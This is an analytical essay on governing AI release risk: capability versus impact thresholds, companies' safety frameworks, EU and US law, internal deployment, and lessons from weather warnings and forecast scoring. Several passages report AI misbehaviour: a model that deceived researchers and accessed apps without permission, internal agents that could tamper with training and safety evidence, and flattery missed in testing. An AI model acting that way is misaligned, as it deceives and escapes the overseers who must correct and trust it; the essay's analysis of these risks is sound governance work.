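By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on access can delay the spread of an ability by a few months at most, because downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. To gain more time, governments would have to control downloadable models and perhaps paid access. Kapoor and Narayanan see no physical bottleneck for AI equivalent to enriched uranium, which nuclear inspectors can track. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner largely accepts that misuse could kill thousands or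 millions of people, but concludes that strict controls on the spread of models would be ineffective and damage freedom.

There is also an economic argument for resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that the value of AI depends on how much of the benefit remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that recovers quickly from incidents keeps more of the benefit.

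But resilience takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they doubt that the US government is good at the funding and coordination that resilience requires. Project Glasswing gives some support to that worry, since by November maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience, which could show where to spend money first but would not fix the weaknesses it found.

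People also disagree about how fast AI will improve. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within about a decade AI will begin to improve itself and become so capable that today's arguments about what it cannot do will no longer matter. Anyone who believes this will not want to rely on slow institutions for protection. But testing before release is useful even if AI improves more slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that such tests, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

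### Using one threshold to set the other

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Regulators or companies first decide how much expected harm is too much. Researchers then work out which abilities would push the expected harm above that limit, and which safeguards would keep it below. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, and the company relies mainly on them to make its decisions.

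In an example with invented numbers, the limit is $50 million a year of added cybercrime from one model. Researchers estimate that, with public access, every 10 points above 40 on a hacking test adds $40 million. The model therefore reaches the limit at 52.5 points, and the developer sets its threshold at 50 to leave a margin. With safeguards that prevent three quarters of the harm, every 10 points adds only $10 million, so the model reaches the limit at 90 points.

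| Test score | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | Public release |
| 50 to 90 | Public release only with the safeguards |
| Above 90 | No public release |

The developer does not have to re-estimate the number of criminals for every new model. But someone has to redo the calculation when attackers or defences change, or the thresholds will no longer match the limit.

Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want the risk limit to inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They would also use the computing power used to train a model as a first filter for picking out models that need testing. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is too loosely related to harm to be the basis for a release decision.

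The hardest part is choosing the limit. In the British nuclear industry, the risk that a plant kills a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For risks in between, a common rule is that the operator must keep reducing them until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Across industries and countries, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

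A 100,000-fold difference reflects choices about what a society will tolerate, not better or worse arithmetic. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make those choices. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), AI developers have taken them over because legislatures and the public have not yet agreed on them.

Anterola and colleagues have since applied this approach to three dangers. They used their cybercrime estimate to work out where to set thresholds, not to decide any release, and they had no figure for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they dropped expected harm because faster research could worsen many dangers rather than lead to harm by a single route. They proposed a threshold for the speed of AI progress instead.

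Companies have mostly skipped the first step. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. These scores cover written commitments, so a company that manages risk well but writes little down would score badly. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make much of the improvement without new research.

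### Three companies' rules

The differences between companies are clearest for cyberattacks. These are the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026, with Anthropic's brought up to date:

| Company | Latest version compared | Threshold for cyberattacks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "High": the model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Capability |
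| OpenAI | April 2025 | "Critical": without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added harm |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | None | |

A model can reach OpenAI's "High" level regardless of how many people can use it. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to an impact assessment because it depends on how much harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore be "High" for OpenAI without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if defenders had already fixed most of the flaws it could find. But Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale" harm, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model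 has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's earlier policy listed cyberattacks as a serious danger but left the threshold undecided, and the company removed the category in February 2026. Two months later, it held back Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. The decision may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could have predicted it from the written thresholds.

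Before the February rewrite, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The rewrite also separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 of a related trap, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its rivals to. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that people had based important decisions on, and that the new version is designed above all for flexibility. Both criticisms are fair. Anthropic is right that one company cannot control the total risk, but it is much harder to hold a company to a promise that depends on what its competitors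 do.

The new policy does require Anthropic to tell the public more. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that covers its models' abilities and safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. It must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. When a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high, even if it proceeds.

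This is close to an impact assessment, but the company is judging its own products. Outside review is required only when the Trust requests it, or when a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information.

One of Anthropic's thresholds also depends on context. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. The first two conditions concern deployment, so the same model could cross this threshold inside an AI company but not in a homework app.

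### What the law requires

As Koessler and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against attackers and report serious incidents. These measures must take account of how severe and probable the risks are, so the law considers context once a model has crossed the computing threshold. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

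California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must cover internal use as well as public release. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. That gives companies a reason to make vague commitments, because a regulator can more easily prove that a company broke a precise commitment.

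California law and New York's RAISE Act use the size of the harm to define the catastrophic risks that companies must address, according to Anterola and colleagues. In both states, the threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither definition sets an acceptable probability, so a company that sees a one-in-1,000 chance of such an event still has to decide for itself whether to go ahead.

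### Harm during testing

In 2026, models from several companies entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In the cases that Anthropic disclosed, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The tests themselves exposed the organisations, without any customer misusing the models.

An assessor should describe a test environment in the same way as any other deployment, including what the model can reach from it. Tests of hacking skill need particular care, because the testers give the model tools and a target. The developer has to secure the environment before the test produces a capability score, so it has to act on the ability it expects the model to have, for example by assuming that a new model is at least as skilled as the last one.

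### Powerful models kept inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Keeping such a model inside the company is the safest option against misuse by criminals, short of not building it, and Anterola and colleagues' exposure multiplier for internal use is close to zero.

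The danger is different if the model itself is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates several kinds of misalignment as less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through internal use. An agent inside an AI company may help train the next model and prepare the evidence about its safety, so it could interfere with both. Multiplying by the number of users would miss this risk, which comes from a few copies of the model with unusually wide access.

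Internal use could also speed up AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, the company crosses its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that probably comes from automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubled progress would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

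On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that one day earlier the company had judged, though not with certainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's overall rate of progress and the second concerns a single model.

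There is also some evidence that full automation has not arrived. In Kapoor and colleagues' first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. Those results concern existing agents, so they do not refute a forecast about later ones.

If one of Anthropic's models crosses the threshold and the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

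Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been debating whether to keep future top models for internal use only. That would keep the models from most criminals. But outsiders would know little about them, and a few companies would have sole use of abilities that nobody else could study or defend against. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

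Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The company also has a review process before internal deployment, but the public analysis can still come weeks after employees start using the model, too late for anyone to learn from it about the risks during those weeks.

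On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed training. Pausing general release limits exposure but does not stop employees from using a model. Delaying training also delays the capability itself, so for a time there is no stronger model that could misbehave inside the company or be stolen.

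Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had announced the pause in an essay that also called for new laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. Of these proposals, the evaluators would help most with the dispute over internal models, because they could examine a model that no customer ever sees.

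### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because of what the model did in internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, including by accessing apps without permission.

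People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. That would have counted as progress on a capability score. The model's behaviour counted against it, and behaviour is also part of the hazard. Capability and bad behaviour make each other more dangerous. A chatbot that ignores its instructions gives the user a bad answer, but an agent that ignores them while working alone for a day may have deleted files or sent messages before anyone looks.

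A developer needs limits on behaviour as well as on ability, and the right limit depends on how widely people will use the model. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of 1,000. A customer who gives it ten tasks a month would see a violation about once every eight years. A service that runs a million tasks a day would have about 1,000 violations daily. The same error rate might be tolerable in a small trial but unacceptable in a public release.

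The press account shows that a developer can stop a launch late, after spending heavily on a model, without waiting for proof that customers would be harmed. The account does not explain how OpenAI weighed the model's behaviour against cost or timing.

### Choosing the rule

Four questions help to decide whether capability or estimated impact should trigger action:

- Can anyone undo the harm?
- Can the developer control exposure?
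- How good are the data?
- Who bears the harm?

The last question matters because the developer earns money from a release while strangers may bear the losses. People who choose a product and understand its dangers have at least accepted some of the risk. Regulators already make such distinctions. Koessler and colleagues cite American oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

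| Danger | Can anyone undo it? | Can the developer control exposure? | Data | Who bears it? | Better trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model that helps with biological weapons | No | No | Almost none | Strangers | Capability |
| Fraud with a hosted model | Often, by repaying victims | Largely | Fairly good | Mostly strangers | Estimated impact |
| Companion chatbot for teenagers | Not always | Yes, if age checks work | Patchy | Young users | Estimated impact, with a strict limit |
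| Research agent inside an AI company | Perhaps not | Only while the weights are secure and the agent stays within its limits | Very little | Possibly everyone | Capability and behaviour, with outside checks |

Sometimes different risks from the same model call for different tests. If a hosted model finds software flaws, the developer can close accounts and defenders can repair much of the damage, which favours an impact estimate. But if someone steals the weights, the developer loses control of the model for good. The developer can therefore use estimated impact to decide who gets access, and a capability threshold to decide how well to guard the weights.

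When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer's first response should be reversible. If a test suggests a dangerous new ability, the developer can hold the release for a month to study exposure and vulnerability. If the resulting risk estimate is reassuring and based on good data, the release can go ahead. If nobody can make a credible estimate and the harm would be permanent, the developer should continue to hold the release.

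## Getting warnings acted on and checking them against what happened

However carefully a developer releases a model, much of the protection depends on people outside the company, such as hospitals that have to install updates and banks that have to question payments. Weather services hoped people would be more likely to act on warnings that described a storm's effects as well as its strength. Researchers have tested this several times, with mixed results.

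### Do impact warnings change what people do?

In 2015, researchers showed 1,364 New Zealanders a warning about an imaginary storm with strong winds. Half saw a warning based on wind speed, and half saw one that also described the likely effects. *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions* (Potter, Kreft and colleagues, 2018) reports that people in the second group felt more threatened and concerned and better understood what might happen, but were no more likely to say they would protect themselves.

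One possible reason, given in Weyrich's ETH Zurich doctoral thesis *To act or not to act* (2020), is that most of the protective actions in the New Zealand survey were precautions such as tying down loose items, and neither warning told people what to do. The impact warning did have a smaller effect, in that fewer people said they would do nothing differently and more said they would check other sources.

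Weyrich then tested impact text and advice separately. In late 2017, 1,121 people in German-speaking Switzerland imagined that they were hiking in the foothills of the Jura when a thunderstorm warning arrived on their phones. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5:

| Warning | "I would stop the hike at once" | "I know how to respond" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.86 | 3.83 |
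| Standard with advice | 3.95 | 4.17 |
| Standard with impacts | 4.01 | 3.95 |
| Standard with both | 4.22 | 4.26 |

Advice did more to help people understand how to respond, while impact text did slightly more to make them want to stop. The two together worked best. In *Exploring protective decision-making in the context of impact-based flood warnings*, participants read nine imaginary flood scenarios, and those who saw impact warnings were more likely to choose a protective action.

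The benefit did not appear in a study of real warnings, *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, by Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues. Between December 2018 and February 2019, the Swiss weather app Wetter-Alarm sent its users wind warnings that linked to a short survey. A random half of the people in the study also received impact text. The study analysed 2,615 replies, of which 1,426 came from people who expected the wind to affect them. About 61% of this group had already changed or cancelled their plans, 30% still meant to, and 9% did not intend to. The impact text had no detectable effect on what people did (P = 0.963).

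People responded more to severe warnings, and to those they read during the wind or less than six hours before it. Weyrich and colleagues suggest that fear drives decisions in a real storm and that a standard warning is frightening enough. They may be right, but their scale probably exaggerates the effect of a short lead time, because it scores someone who has already adjusted a plan higher than someone who intends to cancel one, and people who read a warning the day before have had less time to act. The result is a poor reason to delay warnings.

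The British experiment asked whether people respond differently when they can see how likely and how severe the effects might be. In August 2019, Taylor and colleagues showed imaginary wind warnings to 550 people in London and in Yorkshire and the Humber. One group saw only a colour, another also read a description of likelihood and impact, and a third saw the description and the Met Office's grid. These are the average responses to amber warnings:

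| Amber warning | Concern (0–100) | Intention to act (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 53.9 | 3.2 |
| Likely, moderate impact: text | 51.4 | 3.1 |
| Likely, moderate impact: text and grid | 61.3 | 3.4 |
| Unlikely, high impact: text | 46.4 | 3.0 |
| Unlikely, high impact: text and grid | 54.4 | 3.2 |

People were less concerned when the text described severe effects as unlikely than when they saw only the colour. Their intention to act also fell slightly, but chance could explain that difference. Lower concern can be reasonable, since the event probably won't happen, but it becomes a problem if people skip an easy precaution against a small chance of serious harm. Colours alone were not always clear either, since 26% of the people who saw only colours were more concerned about a yellow warning than an amber one.

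The gains in the Swiss and flood surveys came from people calmly describing what they would do. That may be why the field experiment found no gains, but it also differed in other ways. Its impact text was only a few phrases, such as "falling of big branches", in warnings that already gave advice. The advice cannot fully explain the result, because impact text helped in the Swiss survey even when both versions gave advice. The severity of the weather may also matter, since the app issued no top-level warnings that winter and Weyrich recommends combining impact text with advice only for very severe weather.

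None of these experiments measured injuries or damage. They also compared the wording of warnings, whereas an impact-based service can change when and where it issues them. Shanghai's commuters in 2013 needed an alert before they left home, and better wording at 07:38 would have helped them much less. The experiments studied the public, although emergency services and transport companies may benefit more from knowing the likely effects.

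Evidence on warning systems in general is also scattered. In *Building the evidence on effective early warning systems*, Kumah notes a lack of systematic reviews and is leading one. Kumah cites an estimate that 24 hours' notice of a hazard can cut the damage by 30%, but that figure is for early warnings of any kind, not impact-based ones specifically.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

An organisation can avoid some of the delay after a warning by deciding beforehand what it will do. In anticipatory action, aid agencies agree in advance on the tasks, the money and the trigger for starting the work and releasing the money. The UN's World Food Programme describes triggers as predefined criteria, such as a river's water level or the rainfall over a set period (WFP, 2023). Once the trigger is reached, staff can start work without first raising money.

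In July 2020, forecasts of extreme flooding on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh led WFP to send 4,500 taka (about $53) to each of more than 23,000 very poor households. The money arrived by mobile phone about five days before the flood peaked. The Bangladesh Red Crescent Society used impact-based forecasts to send the same amount to nearly 3,800 households (Kovalevski, 2023, *Effects of anticipatory humanitarian cash assistance to households*).

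Researchers later surveyed more than 9,000 households by phone about the WFP payments. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, reports that recipients were 52% less likely than households that got no cash to have gone a whole day without eating during the flood. About three months later, their children were 3.8% more likely to be eating three meals a day. But WFP could pay only through one mobile-money service, so the households it could not pay may have differed in other ways. The comparison also cannot show how much of the benefit came from paying early, because the other households got no cash at all.

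In a later randomised trial in Bangladesh and Nepal, Christian, Dunsch and Heirman (2025) compared households that received cash within days of a flood with households that received the same help months later. Early payment improved food security and psychological wellbeing overall. WFP reports that it was ready to pay 12,500 households in Nepal $117 each, about $1.5 million in total, and that the triggers were reached three days before severe flooding in October 2022.

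When staff act early, they must choose whom to help before they know exactly where the water will go, which WFP acknowledges can make the targeting less accurate. The trial supports paying early, but it did not test whether a trigger based on impact works better than one based on water level.

### Who would act on a warning about AI

The aid agencies do not discuss AI, but similar plans could help organisations that a new model puts at risk. A general announcement that AI has become better at hacking would not tell a hospital what to do on Monday morning. These invented warnings are more useful:

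| Recipient | Warning | What to arrange in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers | A downloadable model can now exploit the flaw you received a report about in March, and attacks could begin within two weeks | Paid engineers who can test a repair |
| Hospitals | Criminals are likely to target this remote-access program from Monday, and appointment systems could be down for days | Authority to install urgent updates, and practice at working on paper |
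| Schools | A chatbot popular with pupils often fails to direct those who mention self-harm to help | A counsellor for pupils to contact, and a message for parents |
| Police | Callers are likely to imitate relatives' voices and ask older people for urgent payments | A direct line to banks that can freeze a transfer |

A funder could agree to pay for the engineers as soon as any downloadable model passes a chosen hacking test. That would help more than sending more reports to maintainers who already have too many. The funder would base the amount on how many people use the software and how long repairs are likely to take.

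Unlike a storm warning, a public warning about AI also carries the danger that a criminal will read it and attack before hospitals respond. The maintainers may therefore need to receive the technical details privately, while the hospitals are told only to switch off a feature until a repair is ready.

Warnings from several organisations also need to agree. In another of Weyrich's experiments, about 1,200 people compared pairs of rain warnings. When the warnings matched, 79% of people relied on both, compared with 50% when the warnings differed in both text and display. People who saw mismatched warnings were also less willing to change their plans. A hospital could face the same problem if an AI developer advised it to switch off a program that the supplier called safe.

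### How to score a warning

To judge a warning service, a reviewer has to count the harms it missed as well as the warnings it issued. Suppose that forecasters decide once a day whether to warn a city about flooding, and that a year's results look like this:

| | Harm followed | No harm followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| No warning | 6 | 319 | 325 |
| Total | 30 | 335 | 365 |

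The forecasters caught 24 of the 30 harms (80%), and 16 of their 40 warnings (40%) were false alarms. Both figures are needed because a service could catch every harm by warning every day, or avoid false alarms by never warning at all.

The proportion of correct decisions can be misleading. The forecasters were right on 343 of 365 days, or 94%, but a service that never issued a warning would have been right on 92% of days while missing every flood.

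Whether 40% is too many false alarms depends on what they cost. Suppose a more sensitive rule led to 60 warnings and caught 28 harms. That would be 93% of harms, but 53% of the warnings would be false alarms. The 20 extra warnings catch four more harms, so if responding to each warning costs $1 million, the change is worth it only if catching a harm saves more than $5 million. A hospital might therefore accept frequent false alarms about attacks that could stop surgery but not about ones that only slow down its website.

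A warning that gives a probability needs a different test. A reviewer can group forecasts by probability and check, for example, whether events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. If forecasters give ten separate floods a 10% chance each, they should expect about one to happen, so the forecasts for the other nine were not mistakes.

The Brier score measures the error in each forecast. The reviewer subtracts 1 from the forecast probability if the event happened, or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. One score is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even when 80% forecasts are good, a fifth of the events should fail to happen. Over many forecasts, people can expect their best average score if they give the probabilities they believe.

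Stating a forecast's uncertainty may also limit the damage from false alarms. Taylor cites experiments in which people lost less trust after a false alarm if the forecast had included its uncertainty.

### How the Met Office reviews its warnings

According to Clements (2025), *Met Office Weather Warnings*, the Met Office reviews a warning immediately afterwards if the impacts were at least medium. Staff also review the technical forecast and write a report on the event. Each month they prepare an openly subjective assessment for the Public Weather Service's secretariat group, which sets the performance target.

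The Met Office averages its performance over three years. There are usually no more than two red warnings, the most serious kind, in a year, which is too few to judge them by. Even three years would usually give six at most, so one unusual storm could still change the result considerably.

Reviewers also have to choose which version of a warning to score, because forecasters can revise it as a storm approaches. Two days before Storm Éowyn in January 2025, Clements told a parliamentary group that the strength of the wind was still uncertain and the probability of high impacts was low. If reviewers scored only the final version, a service could get high marks for warnings that came too late. They could avoid this by also scoring the version in force at a fixed time, such as 24 hours before the storm.

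### When a successful warning looks false

A warning can look wrong because people acted on it. If a council puts up flood barriers and a street stays dry, the warning looks like a false alarm. Suppose this happened with six of the 16 apparent false alarms in the city example. Then 30 of the 40 warnings were justified, and the true share of false alarms was 25% rather than 40%. Forecasters who believed the 40% figure might issue fewer warnings and leave the next street unprotected.

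Near-miss records can reveal some of these cases. A river gauge may show that the water rose above street level, even though barriers kept the street dry. A hospital can record an attack that failed because staff had installed an update two days earlier. That record shows that the danger was real, but not how far the attacker would have got without the update.

Comparison groups provide stronger evidence. The researchers in Bangladesh and Nepal could estimate the benefit of early payments because they had data on similar households that got the money later. Withholding an urgent security warning for an experiment would usually be wrong, but help is often limited. If engineers can visit only 100 of 200 hospitals in the first month, the organisers can draw lots to decide which ones. If attackers then broke into two of the visited hospitals and eight of the others, the visits may have prevented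 several break-ins, though with numbers this small, luck could explain part of the difference.

### What records of AI harm leave out

Several kinds of records can help to check an AI forecast, but none gives a full count of the harm:

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor | Kinds of harm that have already happened | Cases that reporters never hear about, and victims who don't know that AI was involved |
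| Developers' misuse reports | How people misused a hosted model before the company stopped them | Undetected misuse, and most use of downloaded models |
| Usage data | How many people use a service, and for what | What they did with the answers |
| Crime reports and insurance claims | Losses that victims reported | Unreported losses, and often whether AI contributed |

Incident databases rely heavily on news coverage, so a count can rise because reporters have become more interested in AI, or stay flat while small frauds become more common. Misuse reports have a similar weakness, because a company that improves its monitoring may report more misuse than a careless rival, and so look more dangerous when their totals are compared.

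Crime records also cover only part of the problem. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. That is about 4% of the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues took as the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide. The FBI figure is clearly not a global total, but the gap does not measure underreporting because the two figures cover different places and kinds of loss.

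Some cases are hard to classify. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager had used AI to plan it. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, notes that many details remain undisclosed. A database could list the case as a near miss, but without the conversations and other evidence, nobody can tell whether the AI provided useful help or repeated what the teenager already knew.

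Misuse can also be part of routine activity. Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the armed group Boko Haram uses AI in combat and in its daily operations. If AI makes many ordinary tasks a little easier, there may be no single event to enter in a database, and counting only major attacks would miss that help. Counting every conversation as an attack would exaggerate it.

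### Checking a release forecast

There seems to be no public example of a developer estimating a model's harm numerically before release and later comparing the estimate with measured harm. The nearest equivalents are failures found after release, such as the flattery that OpenAI's tests missed in GPT-4o. These show that a safety check failed, but they don't test an estimate of how many people would be harmed.

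In the invented cyberattack example, the developer could do better by recording its prediction before public release: 360 successful attacks a year with the model and 200 without it. If insurers receive claims for a tenth of the attacks, they should see about 36 claims a year instead of 20. Chance often moves a count of 20 up or down by four or five, so 36 would stand out. The developer would then have to consider other causes, for instance by checking whether claims also rose for attacks the model does not make easier.

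The test is much weaker if the developer acts on its forecast. Under vetted access, the prediction is 216 successful attacks, or about 22 insurance claims, which nobody could distinguish from an ordinary year. The forecast of 360 would remain untested, and critics could cite the quiet year as evidence that the developer had exaggerated the danger. To check whether vetting worked, the developer would need more direct evidence, such as how many hostile applicants it rejected, what vetted users asked the model to do, and whether investigators traced any attacks to those users' accounts.

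### Expert forecasts

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) and members of the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%.

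If such an event happens, the expert forecast will get a Brier score of 0.14 and the public's will get 0.42. If none happens by 2050, the scores will be 0.38 and 0.12. Nobody can calculate the second pair of scores for more than 24 years, which is too late to help with today's releases. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability of 31% that it happens by that year.

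The cybercrime forecasts provide an earlier test. The experts estimated future losses reported to the FBI under slow and rapid AI progress:

| AI progress by 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The 2026 total will show which figure was closer, but little about the effect of AI. Reported losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. If they kept growing at the same rate, they would reach about $27 billion in 2026, $43 billion in 2028 and $87 billion in 2031. A reviewer should therefore compare the experts' forecasts with this projection as well as with the final total. The reviewer must also decide whether AI progress was slow or rapid, and can score only the forecast for that case.

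The exact wording of a forecast also matters. The experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US government's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count because both models had already been released. The order was close to what the forecasters had in mind, but the Forecasting Research Institute was right to keep to its definition, because reviewers who can relax a definition afterwards can make almost any forecast look correct.

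Forecasts of very rare disasters are the hardest to score. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If no catastrophe happens, either estimate will look good, although one is more than 12 times the other. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem with biological risk. Forecasters can also predict earlier steps, such as whether a model will pass a particular laboratory test by a given date. Those predictions would test their understanding of the hazard, though not their estimate of the final harm.

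### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

A forecast can also be about how a disaster will happen. In October 2026, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, made nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack with AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical means. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack.

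The predictions describe the first attack, so nobody can fully score them until one happens. A year without an attack would not show that they were wrong. In the meantime, independent reviewers could settle what counts as "major" and how much an AI model must have contributed for the attack to be "AI-enabled". Otherwise, if an attack contradicted the predictions, people could argue that it was not the kind the predictions covered.

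The reviewers would also need evidence about how the attackers used AI. A company may have logs of conversations with its hosted model, but attackers who ran a downloaded model on their own computer could have deleted their logs. If the evidence is missing, the reviewers should leave a prediction unresolved instead of counting it as right or wrong.

Nine correct predictions about one attack would also be weaker evidence than correct predictions about nine separate attacks. If several rest on the same assumption about how the attackers got the model, they are likely to be right or wrong together. Failed plots could provide more cases to learn from, but plotters caught by police may be less skilled than those who succeed, so reviewers should score the two groups separately.
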